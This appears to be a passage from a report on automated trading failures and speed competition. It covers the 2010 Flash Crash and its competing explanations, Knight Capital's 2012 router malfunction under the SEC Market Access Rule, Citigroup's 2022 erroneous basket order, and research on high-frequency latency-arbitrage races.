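| 0 | 593 |
| 3 | 844 |
| 5 | 1,174 |
| 8 | 2,842 |

With 11 or more resales, each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one further contract, so its sales grow every minute. This model is much simpler than the real market, and k is a guess. Volume rose that afternoon for other reasons, including arbitrage and panic. Still, at the average pace of the previous three days, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours to finish, but during the fall it sold about 2,600 a minute.

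The same fund had made another sale of at least this size within the previous year. For that sale, it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. A simple minimum price would have stopped the 6 May program.

### What the audit trail recorded

The most detailed research on the crash is *The Flash Crash* (2010), by Andrei Kirilenko, who was then at the CFTC, and three co-authors, including Kyle. They used the exchange's audit trail for 3 to 6 May, which identifies the buying and selling accounts in each E-mini trade and shows which side's order was already waiting in the book. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded.

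| Class | Definition | Accounts on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The busiest 7% of accounts that traded a lot and kept their holdings small | 16 |
| Market makers | The rest of the accounts that traded a lot and kept their holdings small | 179 |
| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases over the day of at least 15% of the account's volume | 1,263 |
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales over the day of at least 15% of the account's volume | 1,276 |
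| Small traders | At most nine contracts | 6,880 |
| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else, probably including many arbitrageurs | 5,808 |

Accounts were classified as high-frequency traders or market makers based on their trading on 3 to 5 May, so their actions during the crash could not affect how they were classified.

The 16 high-frequency accounts traded over 1,455,000 contracts on 6 May, almost a third of the total, but rarely held more than 3,000 between them. From 2:32 to 2:45, net sales by fundamental sellers exceeded 80,000 contracts, while net purchases by fundamental buyers were only about 50,000. The gap is close to the 35,000 contracts that the fund's program sold in that time, which is good evidence that the program mattered. It doesn't prove that prices would have held without the program, because other investors were also reacting to the falling price. Selling was still heavy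 during the recovery, but far more buyers had appeared. In the 23 minutes after the halt, net sales by fundamental sellers and net purchases by fundamental buyers both exceeded 110,000 contracts.

To test whether the fast traders behaved differently as prices fell, Kirilenko and colleagues related their holdings, second by second, to recent price changes:

Δy(t) = α + φ × Δy(t−1) + δ × y(t−1) + Σ β(i) × Δp(t−i) + error

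Here y(t) is the group's net holding in second t, Δ means the change since the previous second, and p is the price in ticks of 0.25 points. The sum covers the current second and the 20 before it. On 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders bought about 32 contracts in the same second as a one-tick rise, kept buying for about four seconds, and began to sell ten or more seconds later. Market makers sold about 14 contracts as the price rose, as expected of traders who supply what others want to buy.

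The final version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, which the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016, allowed each coefficient to take a different value during the crash. For high-frequency traders, only one coefficient showed a statistically significant difference while prices were falling, and a joint test did not detect a change. The market makers' trading pattern did change significantly.

This supports a weaker claim than "high-frequency traders behaved normally". The fall lasted less than 14 minutes, so a moderate change in their behaviour could go undetected. In the 2010 version, the estimate for the whole of 6 May was about 11 contracts per tick, down from 32, although Kirilenko and colleagues considered the overall pattern similar. The same behaviour can also have very different effects in different conditions. On a normal afternoon the market could easily have absorbed the 2,000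 contracts that high-frequency traders unloaded before the halt, but on 6 May buy orders were already disappearing.

Kirilenko and colleagues changed their account of high-frequency traders' role in the crash across versions of the paper. In December 2010 they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but had "exacerbated market volatility". The 2011 version had the same abstract, but its introduction added that the traders "could have neither caused nor prevented the fall" without drastically changing their strategies. By May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the traders "did not cause" the crash but "contributed to it by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". The final abstract simply reports that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

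These versions all use the same four days of trading data, and the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the first results appeared, so they differ mostly in interpretation. The final wording is the easiest to defend because, as the paper notes, prices and holdings influence each other and the regression cannot separate cause from effect. But people who quote only the final abstract miss what the earlier drafts said about harm.

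### Competing explanations

The sell program is the best-documented trigger, since it accounts for the timing and size of the imbalance. But it can't be the whole explanation, because prices rose after the halt even though the program was selling more than twice as fast as before. How aggressively it traded is also disputed. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately, while Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were limit orders and half were market orders.

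Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, focus on the traders who should have been buying. They call order flow "toxic" when market makers lose money by trading against it because the other side knows more. Their measure, VPIN, sorts trading into buckets that each contain the same volume V, estimates how much of each bucket was buying and how much was selling, and averages the imbalance over the last n buckets:

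VPIN = Σ |sells − buys| / (n × V)

If three buckets of 1,000 contracts contain 600, 800 and 900 sales, the imbalances between purchases and sales are 200, 600 and 800, and VPIN is 1,600/3,000, or about 0.53. Perfectly balanced trading would give zero. Because the buckets are defined by volume, VPIN updates faster when trading is heavier, which is why Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, consider it suited to fast markets.

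Easley and colleagues report that VPIN rose in the days and hours before the crash, and they argue that the crash might not have happened if liquidity providers had stayed. They also propose a tradable contract based on VPIN to let market makers manage this risk. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied that VPIN peaked after the crash and that its apparent predictive power came mostly from its mechanical link to trading volume. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) responded in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that they do not recommend the method the critics tested. VPIN is hard to trust as an alarm because the results depend partly on how one guesses which trades were buys.

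Toxicity gives market makers a reason to leave, which fits the change in their behaviour that Kirilenko and colleagues found. It does not explain why the collapse came at 2:45 rather than at another time when VPIN was high. The quick recovery also suggests that the sellers knew nothing important about the value of American companies. Market makers may have been protecting themselves against information that did not exist, though they could not have known this at the time.

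Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, attribute the crash to trading in the same index being spread over too many separate markets. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in the E-mini with buyers of the SPY fund. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have broken down during the crash, leaving the seller to depend on the buyers still in the E-mini market.

A withdrawal by arbitrageurs would have been a serious loss, because Kirilenko and colleagues found that opportunistic traders, probably including many arbitrageurs, had absorbed most of the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers. Arbitrageurs who buy the E-mini and sell SPY are protected against a general fall, so they can buy more than an ordinary market maker. Fragmentation also helps to explain the disorder in individual shares. The agencies' May slides mention "self help" declarations, by which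 one exchange stops sending orders to another that it considers too slow, and an increase in the New York Stock Exchange's automatic slowdowns. But the market was just as fragmented on the days before, so this explanation needs a separate trigger.

The spoofing explanation appeared only in April 2015, when American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the CFTC, on 6 May Sarao used a program that kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they rarely traded. At times they made up more than a fifth of the sell orders in the book. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

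His orders probably made the market look weaker than it was, and some programs may have sold or withdrawn as a result. The evidence that he caused the crash is much weaker. He used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. The main research could not have detected him, because Kirilenko and colleagues' data, though unusually complete, include only orders that traded. When the official report came out, an analyst wrongly told WatersTechnology that there had been "no market manipulation".

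The most plausible explanation combines several causes. A large seller used a badly designed rule in a market that was already thin, and market makers and arbitrageurs, who normally help absorb such a sale, cut back at about the same time. Sarao may have made the market thinner still. None of the published evidence shows how much each factor contributed to the fall, and their contributions might have been different if the sale had started an hour earlier.

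### Did high-frequency traders help or harm?

The same analyst said that the most important lesson of the official report was that high-frequency traders were not responsible. These traders have a reasonable defence. The 2011 version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper cites several studies of share and currency markets that found algorithmic trading beneficial in ordinary conditions. Market makers who can update their prices quickly can also risk quoting buying and selling prices that are closer together. High-frequency traders kept trading on 6 May, and their share of E-mini volume fell only from about 34% to 29%, although E-mini traders had no obligation to make markets. They held at most a few thousand contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

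There is some evidence that high-frequency traders also help during other sudden moves. In *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied "mini flash crashes" on Nasdaq, in which a single share's price moves sharply within a second or two. They found that high-frequency traders tend to behave "virtuously" during the crash itself. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues, also using Nasdaq data, found that these traders on average supplied liquidity during extreme moves in single shares, but took more than they supplied when several shares had extreme moves at once.

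This difference matters because a crash like that of 6 May affects almost everything at once. A fast firm can comfortably buy one plunging share if it trades hundreds of others and can hedge with the index. When the whole market falls, it has nowhere to unload the risk, and its different positions lose money together. Evidence from calm days and isolated accidents is therefore of little use for understanding the cases that worry regulators most.

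Critics also argue that volume overstates what high-frequency traders contribute. In the 14 seconds of hot-potato trading, they accounted for about half the volume, but their net purchases were close to zero. An investor who judged the market's depth by its volume would have made the same mistake as the fund's program.

In their 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that fast traders often take the last few contracts at the current price just before it changes, then post new offers at the next price. In the final version's data for 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders made 34% of all purchases that traded immediately against waiting offers, but 58% of those in the last 100 contracts before a price rise. Slower traders about to buy at the old price have to pay the new one, and slower market makers have sold too cheaply. According to the 2010 version, these market makers appeared to lose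 significant sums during the crash, while high-frequency traders made even more than usual.

If staying in the market becomes more expensive, ordinary market makers have a reason to keep smaller positions, which leaves the market less able to absorb a sudden large sale. High-frequency traders could therefore make everyday trading cheaper and crashes worse. This remains a hypothesis. Kirilenko and colleagues say they could not estimate the cost to market makers directly because they had lost access to the data. They opposed taxing high-frequency trading because they expected firms to pass the cost on to other investors, and recommended short trading pauses instead.

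The pause in the E-mini is encouraging evidence for that idea, because the price began to rebound seconds after it ended. Buyers may have used the five seconds to check that the price was real and to enter orders before the auction. But the price had already fallen so far that bargain hunters might have arrived without the pause, and a single case cannot show which explanation is right. The pause also did not protect investors in individual shares, which traded on other exchanges and kept falling.

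### The Treasury market in 2014 and sterling in 2016

In the final version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that such events may be a feature of a "new normal". By then a similar event had occurred in the market for US government bonds. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within about 12 minutes, with no obvious news at the time. Bond prices move in the opposite direction to yields, so this was a sudden rise in price. Five US agencies investigated and found no single cause. Order books had thinned beforehand, fast trading firms' share of volume grew during the event, and banks that normally quoted prices widened the gap between their buying and selling prices.

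The pound fell about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, a quiet hour for trading the currency, and quickly recovered much of the loss. A report published by the Bank for International Settlements again found no single cause, but pointed to the time of day and to automatic selling by traders hedging options. It also noted that when the Chicago exchange halted trading in sterling futures during the fall, some banks that based their quotes on futures prices appear to have withdrawn from the much larger currency market, where no halt applied.

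## 1 August 2012: Knight Capital's faulty order router

The disorder in American shares on the morning of 1 August 2012 came from one order-routing program at Knight Capital, a trading firm in Jersey City. In 45 minutes the program traded more than 397 million shares, almost none of which customers had ordered, and Knight lost over $460 million. By contrast, the sudden price moves of 2010, 2014 and 2016 had several causes, and researchers still argue about how much each one mattered.

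Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, partly as a market maker and partly by executing small investors' orders for brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It settled the regulator's case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

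### Nine years of leftover code

A router takes a "parent" order, such as a customer's order for 1,000 shares, and sends smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent order is filled. Power Peg, an old function in Knight's router, kept a running total of the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders when the total reached the size of the parent order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in the router. In 2005 its programmers moved the running total to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The change left Power Peg without a working stopping condition, which did no harm for seven years because nothing activated it.

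In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Setting the flag to "yes" would activate the new function on servers with the new code, but would activate Power Peg on any server without it. From 27 July a technician installed the new code in stages but missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.

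At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for customer orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per customer order.

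Knight's staff searched for the fault while the router was still trading. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a standard response to a software failure. But the incoming orders still carried the flag, so these servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC did not publish the time of the removal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss came after it.

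### How the router lost money

The invented order book from the start of this report shows how the losses build up. Suppose a customer wants to buy 400 shares. A working router stops after buying the 400 on offer at $10.02, but a faulty one buys every share on offer, including the last 1,500 at $10.10. Knight now owns 3,500 shares that nobody ordered, which cost it $35,265. If it sells them to the buyers in the same book, at prices falling from $10.00 to $9.90, it receives $34,797 and loses $468.

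The loss grows faster than the number of shares. If the router had stopped after 2,000 unwanted shares, the loss would have been $168, or about 8 cents a share. At 3,500 shares the loss is 13 cents a share, because each further purchase is at a higher price and each further sale at a lower one. The loss grows in the same way when a router sells without limit and the firm has to buy the shares back.

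Most of Knight's loss came from the one-sided positions its router built up, which left it owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in another 74. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, attributes the loss to selling overvalued shares back into the market. Sean Gourley, a guest on New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), described the program as buying high and selling low hundreds of times a second. That is a market maker's business in reverse and would also lose money, but it cannot account for most of the loss. If Knight had bought and resold half of the 397 million shares at a loss of two cents each, it would have lost about $4 million.

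Knight's own orders had moved the prices. In 37 stocks, the firm did more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. According to MoneyWeek's *The reign of the machines*, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of about 140 companies, and Knight sold its unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a steep discount.

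### The Market Access Rule

A rule meant to prevent this kind of accident was already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and firms had to comply with most of it from July 2011 and the rest from November 2011. It makes brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange responsible for the orders they send there. The table lists the clauses in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) alongside the failures the SEC found.

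| Clause | What the firm must have | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | A documented system of controls for the risks of market access | An incomplete description, and no adequate procedures for installing code, handling unused code or responding to accidents |
| (c)(1)(i) | Controls that reject orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits | No link between firm-wide capital limits and the sending of orders |
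| (c)(1)(ii) | Controls that reject orders of unreasonable price or size, or apparent duplicates | No adequate check on orders leaving the router |
| (e)(1) | A review, at least once a year, of whether the controls work | Reviews that never considered a router malfunction |
| (e)(2) | A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that mentioned only "processes" to comply |

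The SEC did not charge Knight under clause (c)(2), which requires controls that enforce other trading regulations, or clause (d), which requires the firm to manage its controls itself, with a narrow exception for some customers that are themselves brokers. It did charge Knight under separate short-selling rules, because the router had sold shares short without marking the orders correctly or arranging to borrow the shares.

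The two parts of clause (c)(1) matter most here because they require checks before an order goes out. Knight had such checks, but it applied them before orders reached the router, when the 212 customer orders were normal. It had no adequate way to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight did limit each order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but the limit did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, as the 212 were.

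Knight's systems also put the unexplained trades in an account for trades that they could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit. At the morning's average pace, the router would have passed that limit in about a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. The monitoring program they used displayed no limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

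A kill switch, a control that cuts off one trader, program or system, would have ended the accident even if no one understood what was going wrong. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but none for the router, and no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router carried roughly a tenth of Knight's trading, so switching it off would have been costly on an ordinary day, but much less costly than losing $10 million a minute.

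The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Its compliance staff had meanwhile concluded that the firm met the new rule, after an assessment that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended.

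The SEC argues that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the accident. That is probably true, but a check on the router's output would have caught many other faults as well, including ones nobody had imagined. Knight had not done what the Market Access Rule required, so the case is not good evidence that the rule was badly written. It does suggest that having the rule in force for more than a year was not enough to change a large firm's practice.

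The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, in its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. According to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, exchanges had brought smaller cases, and the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule.

### One failure among many strategies

Knight's losses mostly became other traders' profits, whereas in August 2007 the sellers' losses spread to other funds because those funds held the same shares. The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) reports that other firms' programs detected the mistaken bids and traded against them. Different strategies in the same market can limit a faulty program's effect on prices, because the others can profit by trading against its mistakes.

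Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015) used Knight's accident as a natural experiment in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, since the orders had nothing to do with news about the companies. Shares that Knight bought heavily rose by about 4%, and those it sold heavily fell by about as much. Prices and the gap between buying and selling offers took a day to return to normal. Large investors' trading costs in the affected stocks stayed higher for more than a week, so the rivals who profited from the error did not quickly restore the market to its earlier condition.

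Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012) names TD Ameritrade, Vanguard and Fidelity among the customers that stopped sending it orders. TD Ameritrade nevertheless joined Jefferies, Blackstone, the high-frequency trading firm Getco and others in a $400 million rescue, in return for securities convertible into 73% of the company. The business survived and merged with Getco in July 2013, but the old shareholders had lost heavily because of its weak controls.

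Knight depended on small investors' orders, so it had every reason to be ready when the exchange's new scheme opened, four weeks after the SEC approved it on 3 July. Competition may therefore have contributed to the weak controls, but the SEC's findings do not mention haste, and other groups at Knight had the written procedures for installing code that the router's team lacked. Knight handled a tenth of American share trading with poor controls until the day they failed. A single accident cannot show how many of its competitors were running the same risk.

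A firm's survival also depended on whether the exchanges cancelled its mistaken trades. In August 2013 a Goldman Sachs system sent out expressions of interest as real options orders for about 17 minutes, according to Finextra's *Goldman faces losses over trading system glitch*. The exchanges decided to cancel most of Goldman's trades, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted on the Themis Trading blog. Many of those trades had taken place far from the prevailing prices. Most of Knight's trades were close enough to normal prices to stand, and its error nearly destroyed the firm.

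### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup had far more working controls than Knight when a trader in London made a typing error on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of their value, which created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. A price feed was down, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. The trader checked one field, saw the result of −58,000,000, and took it for the intended sale.

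A window then appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were "soft", and the trader overrode them all with one click, then accepted a final confirmation showing about $196 billion. The figures below come from the *Final Notice* (2024) published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

| What happened to the orders | Value |
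|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system stopped them | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept them | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during the sale | $163 billion |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| They had already sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls therefore held back about 94% of the basket, but the remainder was still about 450 times the size of the intended trade. The execution algorithm then limited the damage because it was spreading the sale over the whole day, unlike the one in 2010, which sold faster as the market fell. The slower selling gave the trader time to notice a strange position at 9:07 and cancel at 9:10, about 14 minutes after the selling began. Even so, an index of large European companies outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

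A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but the firm never introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the turbulence of March 2020 and never reviewed it. Loosening a limit in a volatile market is reasonable, since a tight one interrupts legitimate trades, but it leaves the firm with less protection until someone tightens it again.

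Citigroup's monitoring staff did no better than Knight's. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and its replacements did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, adds that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time but never ran a trade through all of them together. The regulator had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018. The two British fines came to about £61.6 million, more than the error had cost.

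Within two weeks Citigroup restored the 5% price control, cut the limit for a single share from $2 billion to $250 million and introduced a hard block in London on baskets above $4 billion. That threshold is about 70 times the intended size of the trade that went wrong, so if a basket of that size were entered with one extra zero, only another limit could stop it.

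## The race for speed among high-frequency traders

Citigroup's trader took about 14 minutes to notice and cancel a bad order, but a high-frequency firm can lose money to a rival when its cancellation arrives a few millionths of a second late. In a large company's shares, this happens hundreds of times a day without anyone making a mistake. The race for speed therefore shows how ordinary competition affects automated traders, whereas crashes mostly show what happens when something breaks.

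### How a race unfolds

Latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it. Latency arbitrage means profiting by reacting to public information before others can update their prices. Suppose shares in an index fund are worth $100.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 at $99.99 and sell 1,000 at $100.01.

1. The index future jumps in Chicago, so the fund's shares are now worth $100.05.
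2. Ten fast firms, including the market maker, see the new price at almost the same instant.
3. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer at $100.01. The other nine send orders to buy at that price.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation is first, nobody trades. If not, the first buyer gets 1,000 shares for four cents less than they are worth, and the market maker loses $40.

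When news makes a market maker's quote out of date, other firms race to trade against it before the market maker can cancel it, which traders call sniping. If ten equally fast firms are in the race, including the market maker, the market maker loses nine times out of ten on average, even though its rivals know nothing that it doesn't. According to Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, this happens because the exchange processes messages one at a time, so one firm has to be first even when all of them respond to the same news with identical equipment.

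Market makers recover these losses by charging everyone a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. In Budish and colleagues' model, simplified here to jumps of a single size, the gap settles where

I × Q × h = K × Q × (J − h) = N × c

I is the number of trades ordinary investors make in a day, and K is the number of jumps. Q is the number of shares in each trade, h is the market maker's margin per share (half the gap between its prices), and J is the size of a jump. N is the number of fast firms, and c is what each spends on speed per day.

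Suppose the market maker above gets four ordinary trades for every jump. Those trades earn it 4 × 1,000 × $0.01, or $40, and the prize in each race is 1,000 × $0.04, also $40. The market maker loses nine races in ten, so it loses an average of $36 per race and keeps $4. Each rival wins one race in ten, which is also worth $4 on average, so no firm would do better by changing roles. With 100 jumps a day, the ten firms collect $4,000, all of it from ordinary investors. New firms keep entering until the firms spend the whole $4,000 on speed, or $400 each per day.

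The formula contains no term for how fast the firms are. If all ten became ten times faster, investors would pay exactly the same.

### Why every firm pays for speed

Suppose only two firms compete for prizes worth $1,000 a day, and a faster line to Chicago would cost each firm $300 a day. If the firms are equally fast, they split the prizes; if one is faster, it takes them all.

| | Firm B keeps the old line | Firm B buys the faster line |
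|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the old line** | A earns $500, B earns $500 | A earns $0, B earns $700 |
| **Firm A buys the faster line** | A earns $700, B earns $0 | A earns $200, B earns $200 |

Firm A earns more by buying the line whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both buy it and earn $200 each, though they could have earned $500 each if neither had bought it. Any upgrade that costs less than $500 a day leads to the same result, and the two firms face the choice again when a still faster line becomes available.

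Budish and colleagues report that in 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon made it obsolete. By 2021 firms were paying for cross-ocean cables, space on exchange rooftops and trading programs built into hardware, and there were reports of dedicated satellite links.

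### The E-mini and SPY, 2005 to 2011

Budish and colleagues measured the profit available to the fastest traders in one pair of investments, the E-mini future in Chicago and the SPY fund in New York. Over an hour, the two prices move together almost perfectly. In 2011, the correlation between their moves was only about 0.10 over 10 milliseconds and about 0.01 over one millisecond, because one price had usually not yet caught up with the other.

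"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" identified moments when a trader could have bought either E-mini S&P 500 futures or the SPY exchange-traded fund and sold the other at a profit at the displayed prices. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points throughout, or $4 per E-mini contract.

In most businesses, competition lowers profits because rivals accept less. A faster arbitrageur has no reason to accept less, since whoever arrives first takes the whole gap between the prices of the future and the fund. The size of the gap depends on how far the futures price jumps before anyone can adjust the fund's price, and faster computers do not make these jumps smaller. Competition also did not appear to reduce the number of opportunities, which rose and fell with market volatility.

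Budish and colleagues estimate that arbitrage on this pair was worth about $75 million a year. But they studied only one pair, and nobody can tell from displayed prices who tried to trade on them. Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, could still call widespread latency arbitrage "a myth" in 2016.

### Counting races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary order-book data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so if four firms try to buy the same shares and one gets them, the other three attempts do not appear. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identifies the losers from the exchange's own message records, which include its replies to failed orders and to cancellations that came too late. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which had the legal power to demand the records.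 The records cover about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, for the 350 largest companies on the exchange.

A group of messages counted as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two trading accounts acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one of them tried to trade, while the rest tried either to trade or to cancel.
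- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second message arrived too soon to be a response to the first.

The last condition needs a time limit. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firm needed another 29 to react. A message that followed another within that combined time must have been a response to the same outside news. The limit varied with the exchange's processing time, up to 500 microseconds.

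| | FTSE 100 (largest companies) | FTSE 250 (next largest) |
|---|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 | 70 |
| Share of trading value in races | 22% | 17% |
| Average profit per race | £1.95 | £1.55 |

The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the outer edge of the exchange's network after the losing one but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. For a typical FTSE 100 share, the day's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds.

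Coincidence explains almost none of the observed races. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that if messages arrived at random, a FTSE 100 share would have at most four apparent races a day, or 13 if the whole day were as busy as its busiest half-hour. The winners took some risk, because in about a fifth of races they had lost money one second later.

The races cost other traders about 0.5 basis points (hundredths of one percent), or £5 on a trade worth £100,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, would be 17% lower without latency arbitrage. They find that price moves in races account for about a third of that gap. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, a 2026 paper on cryptocurrency exchanges, equates the half basis point with that third, but it is closer to a sixth of the gap, because snipers pay the market maker's margin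 when they trade and so profit by less than the price move.

The most quoted estimate of what the races cost is $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It is also the least reliable, because it scales up nine weeks of data from one exchange to all the others in proportion to trading volume and volatility. The 17% saving assumes that market makers would pass on all the money they stopped losing. The evidence that races happen constantly is much stronger than either estimate. Aquilina and colleagues think that households need not worry about the cost, though it matters to large investors.

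Newer data from other markets are harder to interpret. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) studies the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's public feed and finds separate transactions only microseconds apart. Races are the leading explanation, but the feed leaves out failed attempts, so the paper cannot rule out that one trade prompted the next or that the exchange's systems bunched the orders.

### Which firms the race rewarded

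The fastest firms in London mostly took other firms' quotes. Six firms won 82% of races. Four of those six together won 54% but supplied only 11% of the shares traded in races, while firms outside the top six supplied 58%. The most common race trade was a fast specialist taking a slower firm's quote, whereas in Budish and colleagues' original model some fast firms quoted and others sniped.

In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) tested whether speed itself was profitable. They used Swedish regulatory records for 25 large companies' shares from 2010 to 2014, which identify the firms behind each trade on every trading venue. Sixteen firms that described themselves as high-frequency traders were active enough to study. To time each firm, Baron and colleagues found cases where somebody traded against its waiting order and the firm then sent an immediate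 order in the same share. They measured the firm's speed by the fastest 0.1% of those reactions.

The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. A firm's speed rank predicted its revenue, and its absolute speed added little to the prediction. A firm that halved its reaction time while its rivals did the same gained nothing, as in the payoff table. The fastest firms earned no more per krona traded than the others, but they took more of the trading opportunities.

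Fast firms might earn more because they are also good at other things, so Baron and colleagues studied two occasions, in March 2011 and September 2012, when the Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections to its computers. Some firms moved up the speed ranking and others down, and those that moved up earned more. This is good evidence that rank matters, but it isn't conclusive, because firms chose whether to buy the connections and those with the most to gain had the most reason to buy them.

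Revenue was very unequal among firms. The median firm made 6,990 kronor a day in these shares, about $900, while a firm at the 90th percentile made 61,354. Concentration did not decline over the five years, even though new firms entered. Entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014), in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, had already found that revenue in the E-mini went persistently to a few top firms, a pattern they called "winner-takes-all".

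Most of the Swedish firms also ended the day holding almost no shares. This result was not built into the sample, because Baron and colleagues identified the firms by the firms' own descriptions and not by small holdings. Virtu, one of the firms, told investors before it listed its shares that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. Firms in the race therefore benefited from being cautious about their own inventory, but that caution did little for the rest of the market on 6 May 2010.

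Each safety check on an outgoing order takes time, so a firm that wins races by 5 microseconds has a reason to remove any check it can. The Market Access Rule, which Knight broke, limits how far American brokers can go in removing these checks. None of these studies measured whether firms removed checks to win races, so the idea is plausible but untested.

Firms can also survive without being among the fastest. Only about half of the Swedish firms reacted nearly as fast as the leaders, and the reaction time at the 90th percentile was half a second. The slower firms presumably made their money from better forecasts or from serving customers.

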